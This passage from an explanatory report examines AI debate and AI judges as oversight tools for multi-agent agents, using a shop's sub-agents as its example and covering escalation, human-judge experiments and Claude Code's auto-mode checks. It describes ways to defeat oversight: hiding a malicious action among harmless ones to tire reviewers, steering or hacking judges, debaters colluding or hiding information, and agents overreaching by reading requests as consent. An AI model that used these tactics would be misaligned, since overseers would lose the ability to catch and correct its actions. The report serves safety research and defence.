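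Reviewer fatigue also gives a sub-agent a way to cheat. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one past the reviewer 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. In the shop, a sub-agent could raise dozens of trivial disputes before the one it needs to win.

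An AI judge can at least read every record in full. Wang and colleagues used a language model to read the records of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. They list controls that could have caught most of these failures, including independent judges that read the neglected evidence.

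### Five stages of handover

Engineers describe a person's position relative to a system's "loop" of deciding and acting. A person is "in the loop" when the system waits for their decision, and "on the loop" when it acts without waiting but they watch and can step in. The meaning of "over the loop" is less settled, but it usually describes someone who sets the rules and reviews overall results.

| Stage | Who can still stop an action | Position of people |
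|---|---|---|
| A person decides every dispute | The person, every time | In the loop |
| An AI recommends a verdict and a person decides | The person, every time | In the loop |
| An AI decides and escalates hard cases | The person in escalated cases; in the rest, only the AI judge, unless someone is watching live | In the loop for escalated cases; on the loop for the rest if someone is watching |
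| An AI decides everything and people check an audit sample | Only the AI judge beforehand; people can later reverse some actions or suspend the judge | On the loop if they can intervene in time, otherwise over it |
| People set only the rules | Only the AI judge in a particular case; people can change the rules or shut the system down | Over the loop |

When the AI only recommends, the shop's manager can still stop any deletion, but a manager who signs nearly every recommendation hardly uses that power. This stage is more useful as a test of the AI, especially if the manager decides before seeing its verdict. The shop can then count how often the manager and the AI disagree and examine those cases.

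The largest change comes when the AI starts to decide which disputes a person sees. From then on, a person reviews a mistaken verdict before it takes effect only if the AI judge or a fixed rule sends it to them. People can still check a share of verdicts afterwards (an audit sample), but the shop may discover a bad deletion only once the records are gone. It can then correct the judge, but only for mistakes that the sample reveals.

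A system can use different stages for different disputes. The shop could let an AI judge settle arguments over the wording of product pages, with a weekly audit, while its manager decides every permanent deletion. Some disputes may need no judge once people have set clear rules. Naming a leader and stating the group's priorities improved results in the shared-budget setting that Paliskara and colleagues tested.

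Anthropic handed Claude Code's permission decisions to AI in stages. The agent originally asked the user before each command or file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced automated approval as a research preview on one subscription plan. In August 2026, after the tests described above, the company made automated approval the default for individual and team plans, while large businesses still had to opt in. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

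A system should move to a later stage only after testing shows it is ready. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for this. An organisation sets a reliability target and tries several escalation rules on one set of cases. It picks the cheapest rule that meets the target, then tests that rule, unchanged, on fresh cases. The shop could do this with old disputes about backups, because it can find out who was right. For disputes about how much privacy matters, the target could only be agreement with particular people, and the shop would have to specify which people.

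### Ways to build an AI judge

The simplest method is to give a general-purpose model written rules. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) describes the usual forms, in which the model scores one answer, compares two, or works through a checklist, sometimes after seeing example verdicts. The shop's rules might forbid deleting anything until somebody has restored a backup, and require the shop to keep records related to an open complaint.

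Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working version. The model's instructions explain how to work out what a command really does and whether the user authorised it. A company can edit the lists of what to trust, block and exempt, and the default block list has more than twenty rules. Each action that reaches the model first goes through a quick yes-or-no check, set to lean towards blocking, and only flagged actions go on to a slower check that reasons step by step. The second check cuts wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary traffic, but it also raises the share of dangerous actions the system misses from 6.6% to 17%, in a set of 52 real cases where the agent had gone too far.

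The system also checks each task that an agent hands to a sub-agent. The sub-agent receives the task as if it were the user's own instruction, so a later check might wrongly treat it as approved by the user. When the work comes back, the system checks everything the sub-agent did.

Anthropic kept the agent's explanations from this judge so that the agent could not talk the judge into a bad decision. Putting them back, along with the results of the agent's actions, made the judge worse at catching overreach, perhaps partly because a shorter record is easier to judge. This is a reason to test whether a particular AI judge does better with the arguments or with only the proposed actions and the evidence. It does not refute debate, because Anthropic's agent had no opponent to expose its bad arguments.

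Another method is to train a model to predict human verdicts, as Irving and colleagues planned. People judge many debates, and the model learns to estimate from a transcript how likely a person is to side with each debater. Nobody has to turn people's values into rules, but the model will also learn to predict people's mistakes. If half the reviewers are cautious and half pragmatic, it may predict a 50% chance of each verdict in a case where every reviewer feels certain. The shop should escalate such a case, but it would then need a rule for choosing the reviewer.

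A developer can also use a model from an earlier generation to judge debates between newer ones. People have had longer to find the older model's faults, and it may be less able to take part in a sophisticated deception, but it may also be less able to follow the arguments. Wang and colleagues point out that using a different model as judge helps only if its errors differ from those of the model it checks, and successive models from one company may have learned from much of the same data. Developers can combine these methods, for example by giving an older model written rules and then training it on human verdicts.

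### What to escalate

One kind of escalation rule depends on the action. For example, the shop could send every permanent deletion to a person, however sure the AI judge is. Another kind escalates a case when the judge's stated confidence falls below a threshold, although confidence is an imperfect sign of correctness. A third kind depends on how the whole system is behaving. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests that the program coordinating the agents should call for human review when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting costs. Claude Code returns to asking the user after auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

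How doubtful the system must be before it asks a person should depend on the harm a mistake would do. Turan assigned a penalty of 50 to allowing an action that the system should have blocked, and a penalty of 1 to asking a person about a safe one. If every action is one of those two kinds and asking always carries a penalty of 1, the system should ask whenever the chance that the action should be blocked is above 1/50, or 2%. On Turan's deliberately difficult cases, escalating almost everything gave the lowest penalty. The calculation assumes that reviewers never tire, so following it can produce enough requests to make human review fail.

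Suppose the shop grows until its agents produce 1,000 disputes a day, and a person needs five minutes for each. Reading them all takes about 83 hours, or more than ten people's working day. If the AI judge escalates 10%, people need about eight hours, which is a full day for one person. The overall accuracy is

e × h + (1 − e) × a

where e is the share of disputes escalated, h is the people's accuracy on those disputes, and a is the AI judge's accuracy on the rest. Here e is 0.1. Suppose also that people get 90% of the escalated disputes right, and that the AI judge, if it decided all 1,000 alone, would get 80 wrong. The value of the eight hours then depends on where those 80 mistakes fall.

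| | AI judge is usually unsure when wrong | AI judge is usually confident when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its mistakes among the 100 escalated disputes | 60 | 10 |
| Its mistakes among the other 900 | 20 | 70 |
| Its accuracy on the other 900 (a) | 97.8% | 92.2% |
| Overall accuracy with human review | 97% | 92% |

In the right-hand column, the shop pays for eight hours of human work a day and gets the same accuracy as if the AI judge had decided everything. Even reviewers who never made a mistake would barely help. They would raise overall accuracy to only 93%, because 70 wrong verdicts never reach them.

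Such a mistake could easily happen in the dispute over customer records. Both sub-agents quote a log that shows the backup finished successfully. The AI judge is 99% sure that the shop can restore the records, so it rules for deletion without escalating the case. The log is accurate, but somebody has since replaced the decryption key, so the shop can't restore the backup. Requiring a test restoration before any permanent deletion will catch this error, which a rule based on confidence will miss.

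Anthropic found a similar pattern in its own system. In most of the misses it examined, the automated check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the check counted the request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a checker accepts the errors it encounters in practice, because high overall accuracy can hide a high rate of accepted errors. In the invented example, the AI judge is 92% accurate when working alone in both cases, but 25% of its mistakes are not escalated in one case and 87.5% in the other.

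Real systems differ in this way too. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 cases in which an agent had to answer a question about a patient's medical record. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify for a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. At 1,000 cases a day and five minutes per review, GPT-5.4 would need eight more hours of human work each day. The study used past records rather than a live deployment, but it shows why choosing an AI judge by its accuracy alone could lead to more human review than necessary.

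### When to act, ask, trust or intervene

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models escalation as a game between an AI agent and a person. At each step, the agent either acts alone ("play") or asks for oversight ("ask"), while the person simultaneously chooses to let the action proceed ("trust") or to examine it ("oversee"). The person can change the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the person oversees.

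In a debate-based runtime, the AI judge would be the agent in this game. It plays when it acts on its own verdict and asks when it escalates the case. The person on duty trusts when they let the case through without reading it and oversees when they read it.

Their main theorem says that if switching from asking to acting benefits the agent, the switch cannot harm the person. It needs two conditions:

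- The game is a Markov potential game. Whenever one player changes strategy, the change in that player's expected reward equals the change in a single function, Φ, that both players share.
- The person does not benefit from being asked for its own sake. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption.

The person's expected reward is Φ plus a remainder, U, that depends only on the agent's strategy. If the agent gains by acting alone, the first condition means that Φ has not fallen, and the second means that U has not fallen. The person's expected reward therefore has not fallen either.

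The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small costs for asking and overseeing. In one of their experiments, the penalty was 50 and each cost was 0.1. Suppose that a single action has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and that oversight always makes it safe. The expected rewards are:

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
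|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −5.0 | −5.1 |
| Agent asks | −5.1 | −0.2 |

It is clearly best for the agent to ask and the person to oversee, and with these figures that remains true until the risk falls below 0.4%. But if the agent usually acts without asking and the person usually trusts it, neither gains by changing alone. Asking is wasted when the person isn't reading, and so is time spent watching an agent that never asks. Overman and Bayati prove that there is a safe arrangement that uses as little oversight as possible and that neither side can improve on alone without giving up safety. Their proof does not guarantee that the agent and the person will learn it.

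In one of Overman and Bayati's experiments, an agent had learned a route through a small grid world before the researchers put lava across it. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero as the agent and its overseer learned when to intervene. The researchers then trained two language models, one as the agent and one as the overseer, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. At risky steps, the agent asked the overseer 99.4% of the time and the overseer examined the action 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, those figures were 3.9% and 2.7%. Because a language model stood in for the human overseer, the experiment leaves out the human fatigue that makes the problem hard.

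The researchers also had to specify which steps were risky and how bad each outcome would be, which is much easier for an untested backup than for a dispute about privacy. The assumption that people find it a burden to be asked is also doubtful in disputes about values. A manager may find questions about backups a nuisance and still want a say in what the shop owes its former customers, even if the AI judge would have reached the same verdict.

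## The case that neither a human nor an AI judge is enough

Sceptics argue that choosing between a human and an AI judge doesn't solve the main problem, which is that a debate can leave either one unable to reach the right verdict. Sometimes the debaters themselves can't find the flaw in an argument. Even when they can, one of them sometimes steers the debate to a question that the judge will get wrong.

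### Flaws that neither side can find

Recursive debate relies on the challenger to tell which branch of an argument is false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use prime numbers to show how this can fail. Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. It isn't, because it equals 89 × 97. A number that isn't prime always has a divisor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 93, so Alice splits her claim like this:

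- 8,633 is prime.
  - No number from 2 to 30 divides it.
  - No number from 31 to 60 divides it.
  - No number from 61 to 92 divides it.
    - No number from 61 to 76 divides it.
    - No number from 77 to 92 divides it.

Bob finds the divisor 89, picks the third range and then the last one, and wins. But suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters can quickly test that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find a divisor. Bob knows that one of Alice's claims is false but not which. If she splits each range into ten and Bob picks at random, he has a one in ten billion chance of still being in the right range after ten levels.

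Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, and she doesn't need to. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it emerged in debate experiments.

A better judge would not help, because Alice's argument would look the same if the number were prime. A judge who sides with her whenever Bob's chosen range holds up will reward the lie, and one who sides with Bob whenever he insists there is a flaw somewhere will reject honest arguments too. Bob could ask the judge to run the quick test, but there usually isn't such a test for a well-founded suspicion. In the shop, the privacy sub-agent might claim that nobody will ever need any of 40,000 old records, and offer one subclaim for each record. The compliance sub-agent may know from experience that a few customers will dispute a charge, but it can't say which.

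### Probabilities instead of a challenge

In prover-estimator debate, the response from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, says whether the main claim is true. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
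4. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge, whose answer shows how far off Bob was.

If Alice has named the right direction, she earns more the larger Bob's error is, and Bob loses the same amount. She can also earn a reward at each level if Bob's probabilities for the subclaims are inconsistent with the probability he gave for the claim above them.

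With ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He can then be certain that the main claim is false while giving each range a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the divisor is, so she will probably pick a true range, and Bob will be off by only ten percentage points. One level down, he will be off by about one percentage point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by lying, and Bob doesn't have to find the divisor.

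The same arithmetic can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one. Bob can still say that exactly one is false. He is again off by only ten points on each, so Alice earns little for telling the truth. The protocol can't distinguish this argument from the obfuscated one, so it rejects both.

An honest prover can therefore count on winning only with a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε. Li and colleagues use the same ρ to measure fragility. For ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10, so an error of 10% on each is enough to overturn the conclusion. In their example of 66 supporting papers out of 99, Bob would have to be off by about 25 points on each supporting paper. The rewards also grow by a factor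 of ρ at each level, so an honest Alice gains more when Bob's lie is eventually exposed than she lost earlier.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to distrust an argument that depends precisely on many imprecise human judgements. Mathematical proofs do depend on every step, but the researchers suggest that a computer could check those instead. There may be other questions, though, where both debaters know the answer but can find only unstable arguments. The protocol will reject a true answer to such a question.

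The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's. Li and colleagues later removed both limits with a protocol that makes honesty the best policy on each question, whatever the opponent does, but it still covers only stable arguments. In the prover-estimator proof, the bound on Bob's computation also includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so the prover-estimator protocol suits arguments that split into only a few parts at a time.

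Bob also never makes a case of his own and gives only percentages. That may be enough for a dispute about a backup, but in a dispute about what the shop owes former customers, the judge would hear reasons from only one side.

The protocol did badly in a small training experiment. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long reading passages. The agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can learn, and think that larger models alone wouldn't fix it. Their models had only about one billion parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a capable model would do. But the mismatch they describe fits a gap in the theory. The proof shows that a good strategy exists, but it constructs Bob's probabilities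 by a method that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find the strategy some other way.

### How a perfect judge can be wrong

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled a judge who reasons perfectly. In their model, the world is a long list of facts, and the debaters take turns revealing one true fact each. The judge knows how likely every possible world is and updates correctly on each fact, but hears only N facts from each side. If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, an honest debater can reveal them all without help, and the judge will reach the right answer. If it depends on even one more, the judge's answer can be as wrong as possible.

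Neither judge is enough, partly because one side may have more to prove. It takes twelve turns to show that a backup passed all twelve of its checks, while the opponent only has to change the subject. A dishonest debater can also stall by using one turn to allege a problem that takes several turns to disprove. On some questions each new fact reverses the answer, so the judge sides with whoever spoke last.

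Swapping the speaking order can expose that last failure. If the judge would end at 70% in one order and 30% in the other, a debater can successfully defend an answer at least 20 points from the truth. The test won't catch every failure, because the judge may be equally wrong in both orders if the debate is too short to cover the twelve checks.

Telling the truth works best when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. Each piece then multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, whatever the order. Suppose nobody can test the shop's backup and the odds that it works start out even. Three facts in its favour multiply the odds by 4, 3 and 2, and two facts against it divide them by 6 and 2. The final odds are 24 to 12, or a 67% chance that it works. If both sides present their strongest facts first, the judge puts the chance at 40% after one round, 50% after two and 67% after three. A verdict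 after one round would have gone against the side with the stronger evidence overall. Stopping early does no harm when the two sides' remaining evidence is equally strong.

It is hard to check that evidence is independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum note, considers what happens when a hidden flaw affects every piece of evidence. If five independent sources are each wrong 5% of the time, a majority will be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. If all five copied their figures from one faulty database, the majority will be wrong 5% of the time, and checking the sources one by one will not reveal the difference. The current definition of stability allows for errors that occur together, so the guarantee for prover-estimator debate still holds. But adding more sources with the same flaw doesn't make the conclusion safer.

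### Steering the judge into a mistake

Real judges also make mistakes, and a debater can look for them. Suppose a judge would get 100 of 10,000 possible claims about backups wrong. An auditor who tested claims at random would find the judge about 99% accurate. If debates ended on random claims, only about 1% of verdicts would be wrong.

But debaters choose where a debate ends. Suppose a dishonest debater can word its one false claim in 300 ways, each with an independent 1% chance of fooling the judge. There is then a 95% chance that at least one works. The debater uses that wording, the honest opponent correctly attacks the false claim, and the judge rules against the opponent. In the shop, the judge might trust the backup log too much. A dishonest challenger can also attack a true claim that the judge wrongly thinks is false.

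Judge hacking, in which an agent wins by exploiting a judge's mistakes, doesn't require an intention to deceive. Training reinforces whatever wins, including wordings that win because the judge got something wrong. Such mistakes may be easier to find in an AI judge because a training run can consult it thousands of times, but human judges make them too.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater's style could steer human judges. They had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style: longer arguments, jargon, logical fallacies, or heavy reliance on an early piece of information. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The study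 was too small to show that any one of the four styles worked by itself.

Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so an ordinary debater's style might have less effect. But a debater in training would also keep whatever worked, so the selection is a fairly realistic test of judge hacking. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, which a judge could fairly give some weight.

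Rules can block some of these tricks, but someone has to know about a trick before they can write a rule against it. For example, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) instructs its judge to reject any mathematical solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it, because the debater might have invented the result.

### Allowing for a share of errors

Irving proposed a more general defence in 2025, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention as a direction for further work. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share of claims, such as 1%, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may overrule the judge on any claims he likes, up to 1% of the total. He can correct a mistake that Alice's case depends on, but he can also overrule correct answers, so Alice wins only if her case would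 survive any set of errors within the limit. This works in theory if both debaters have unlimited ability.

The difficulty is deciding what the 1% is a share of. If it is a share of the 10,000 claims that the judge might ordinarily face, Bob can overrule 100 of them. A debate about the shop's backup might involve only 20 of those claims, so Bob could overrule all 20 and defeat even an honest Alice. If it is a share of the claims that debates actually reach, Bob has much less freedom, but nobody can assume that the judge is wrong on only 1% of them, because debaters may steer towards the claims that the judge gets wrong.

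Bob also has to be consistent about which claims he would overrule. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and consulting that copy about every claim, resetting it each time. The copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, perhaps more than is realistic.

Someone must then choose the limit. One way is to have experts spend much longer on a sample of claims and see how often the judge was wrong. This is possible for claims about backups, but on questions of value the experts might just disagree with each other. Another way is to raise the limit until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little. The limit would then reflect how much caution the developer can accept, which may not match how often the judge is wrong.

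### Why a jury needs different kinds of judge

A jury can be harder to hack than a single judge. Suppose three judges each get 100 of the 10,000 claims wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority will be wrong on only about three claims, so a debater has about three claims to exploit instead of 100. If the three judges are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, the debater still has 100.

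The underlying idea is Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century. If jurors judge independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows when each juror is right more than half the time, and less reliable when each is right less than half the time. Jurors who are right about most claims may still be wrong more often than not about the claims a debater selects to fool them. If each of three jurors has a 40% chance of being right about such a claim, the majority will be right only 35% of the time.

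The AI judges in *SLMJury* (2026) had too much in common for a jury to help. The best jury of three models was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. The paper's formula for the error of a panel implies that K judges whose mistakes have a correlation of c are worth

K / (1 + (K − 1) × c)

independent judges. If c is 0.5, nine judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges can be worth more than two. A person, an AI model and a program that checks the logs may therefore make a better jury than nine similar models, even if some of those models are individually more accurate than the person. Disputes about values also need jurors with different values, but for another reason: a varied jury represents more of the people whom the verdict affects. Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply if those disputes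 have no right answer.

Researchers also haven't settled how best to combine the jurors' judgements. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether giving more weight to more confident human judges would improve training. That could backfire if a debater has learned to make judges confident.

### Debaters who cooperate

All these protocols assume that each debater tries to win. If the debaters cooperate, they can hide a flaw that either could easily have exposed. The main defence is the zero-sum reward, under which a debater scores lower if it doesn't point out the other's mistake.

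Over many debates, however, the losses can cancel out. Suppose two copies of a model both avoid mentioning a certain kind of security flaw. The silence helps each copy about as often as it hurts. The reward gives them no reason to agree to this, but it does little to stop them if both have a goal that the reward doesn't measure.

Training can break up a pact to stay silent about a flaw, because a debater who mentions the flaw wins that debate, and the reward encourages it to do so again. This works only if a debater sometimes mentions the flaw, and it doesn't work for sub-agents that never train on verdicts. Debaters may also be able to coordinate through their arguments, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues list hiding information in subclaims as an unsolved problem.

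A system's designers can make collusion harder by using models from different developers and giving them no way to communicate privately. They can also plant a mistake in one side's case and see whether the other side reports it. In the shop, they could have the privacy sub-agent cite a backup that doesn't exist. If the compliance sub-agent doesn't report this, it may be colluding or careless, but either way the judge shouldn't rely on it to find mistakes.

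### Agents that act over time

Another complaint is that debate suits a finished answer better than an agent's work in progress. The theorists' examples tend to involve finished work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate about a completed change to a program, where the dispute narrows to which version of a software library is installed. Li and colleagues use an agent's completed research paper and code.

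An agent may take hundreds of steps, and the harm may come from a combination of steps that each look reasonable. One week, the shop's privacy sub-agent shortens how long the shop keeps backups. The next week it retires an old decryption key, and the week after that it asks to delete the customer records. A judge who hears only the dispute over the deletion may not realise that the first two actions mean it would be irreversible.

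A critic raised a version of this objection in an online discussion of Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to AI safety, which includes debate. They asked whether people would have to keep stopping the agent to review another debate. One of the researchers behind the approach replied that the debate could take place afterwards, without stopping the agent. The critic then asked whether debate would only detect problems in deployed systems, without preventing them. The researcher expected that it would indeed serve as an audit.

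They also disagreed about AI judges. The critic would assume that a human judge wants to find the truth, but not that an AI judge does. Under Google DeepMind's approach, an earlier, already aligned model would judge a newer one. The critic replied that no fully aligned model exists, and expected each generation to be no better aligned than its judge. The researcher thought alignment could either improve or worsen across generations. It could improve because a more capable model is also better at finding the situations in which it would misbehave, and developers can use those to train its successor.

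A judge who reviews all three weeks together afterwards can see what the privacy sub-agent's actions add up to, which is harder to see from any one of them. But the judge can't restore the deleted records, and the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues has the same weakness. Later review is therefore enough only for reversible actions, and any check before a permanent deletion has to cover the agents' earlier actions as well.

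## How accurately people judge debates on technical and factual questions

These weaknesses matter less if judges still usually reach the right verdict. Researchers can measure accuracy only when they already know the answer, so most experiments use factual questions. The judge usually chooses between two answers, one of them correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Results for human judges range from no benefit from debate to 88% accuracy, and much of this variation is probably due to differences in what the judges could see and what they already believed.

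### Short debates that did not help

Early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), freelance writers read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question about a story, one writer argued for the correct answer and another for a wrong one, each with up to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, and the bonus was five times larger if that answer was wrong.

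The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question, with the whole story on the screen. Depending on the round, they saw the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, or the story with both sides' quotations and arguments. Parrish and colleagues report separate figures for about half of the questions. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations and 71.7% with the quotations and arguments, so adding the arguments did not help. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had stopped reading the arguments or never started, because they found them misleading.

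Neither writer had seen the other's argument, so neither could rebut it. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up experiment, added a rebuttal to each argument, kept only the better half of a pool of judges and gave them five minutes per decision. The judges were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and rebuttals and 74.8% with the quotations alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

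These judges could also abstain. When Parrish and colleagues changed the scoring to favor abstaining unless a judge was at least 75% sure, the share of wrong answers fell from 20.7% to 13.3% among judges who had read the debate and from 17.5% to 13.7% among those who had not. The incentive to abstain prevented more mistakes than the arguments did.

In both experiments, the comparison group had the evidence each side selected and could search the story for more. The experiments therefore tested whether arguments help people who already have the evidence, and found no gain.

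### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In later experiments, the judge could not read the story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used 19 people as debaters and judges, including 12 students from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct, then either stopped or accepted a small penalty to hear more.

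Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Some questions were ambiguous, so Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%. Consultants defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. They could leave out the passage that would have exposed them, and there was no opponent to quote it.

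When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations, and it argued poorly for wrong answers. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and 74% when it defended a right one. These results make consultancy look safer than it would be with a more persuasive model.

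Michael and colleagues also examined the wrong verdicts in the human debates. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after changing sides. These percentages are rough because they come from only about 25 wrong verdicts. To prevent judges from stopping too early, Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round after the first one and after any change of mind, which a debate-based runtime could easily do.

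In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters by making them more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that could not see the story picked the one most likely to convince a judge. The researchers selected 21 human judges from a group of 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well, and gave each judge 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers.

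Some of these judges could question the debaters between rounds, but this did not change their accuracy. In the informal debates that Irving and Askell ran, asking questions had corrected a judge's misunderstanding of the dispute. Judges may be less likely to misunderstand a dispute about a short story in that way.

Khan and colleagues also tested how the persuasiveness of AI debaters and consultants affected AI judges. Judges became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because the extra skill helped the side with the correct answer more. This supports the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the truth is in a text that both sides can quote. It is weaker evidence about debaters who learn to exploit a judge, because picking the best of 16 drafts, as the study did, selects much less strongly for exploiting the judge's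 weaknesses than a long training run. Training that encourages honesty may also have made the models worse at arguing for falsehoods.

### Why a hidden text favours debate

A judge who has never read a story has no mistaken beliefs about it. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. Almost any relevant passage is useful to a judge who starts out that uncertain.

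The software also guarantees that quoted passages appear in the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without this guarantee, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true, and the judge could not tell. With it, a debater can mislead only by choosing and interpreting genuine quotations, and the opponent, who has read the same story, can usually find a passage that corrects the false impression. The researchers had also chosen questions on which careful readers agreed, so the story generally contained decisive evidence.

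The comparison also favors debate in two ways. Consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and the main comparisons in both experiments had no group of judges who saw the two sides' quotations without their arguments. Parrish and colleagues had such a group, and it did as well as the judges who also read the debate. Part of the rise from 60% to 88% may therefore come from the quotations. How much is unknown, because the judges in Parrish and colleagues' study could also search the story themselves.

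In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, an AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, more often than people judging debates. If the shop could trust an AI to read its backup log and report honestly, it would do better to ask that AI than to hold a debate. Debate is meant for cases where the shop can't trust an AI to do this.

### Debates on unfamiliar science and technology

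Carro and colleagues ran their experiments without a hidden text. Their 507 participants judged claims about ten subjects, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Participants first answered a general question about what they believed, such as whether anyone has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific claims. In one pair about American policy in the 1970s, the first claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The second was that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. The first claim is true. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate about the two claims, and chose again.

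Each person judged only one dispute, under one of five conditions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each point.

| Condition | Before | After the arguments | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a question about a different claim on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
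| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant after Carro and colleagues correct for multiple comparisons. Of the 92 people in that debate condition, 19 changed from the wrong answer to the right one and four changed from right to wrong. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, 16 moved to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Half the consultants were defending a falsehood, so this is roughly what one would expect if people followed whichever consultant they got.

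Even so, a judge who is right 57.6% of the time is far from reliable and would get about 42 of every 100 disputes wrong. The figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 92 answers, 53 of them correct, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%. The evidence that people improved is therefore stronger than the evidence that they ended up better than a coin toss. The final scores alone also don't establish that debate works better than consultancy, since chance could explain the gap between 53 out of 92 for debate and 39 out of 80 for consultancy.

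Carro and colleagues balanced their participants so that about half began with the correct general belief and half with the wrong one, removing people at random from any group that was too large. This let them count both the people whom debate corrected and the people whom it misled, but it also made the overall score depend on the mix they chose. Among people who began with the correct general belief, accuracy on the specific claim rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Among those who began with the wrong one, it rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below half.

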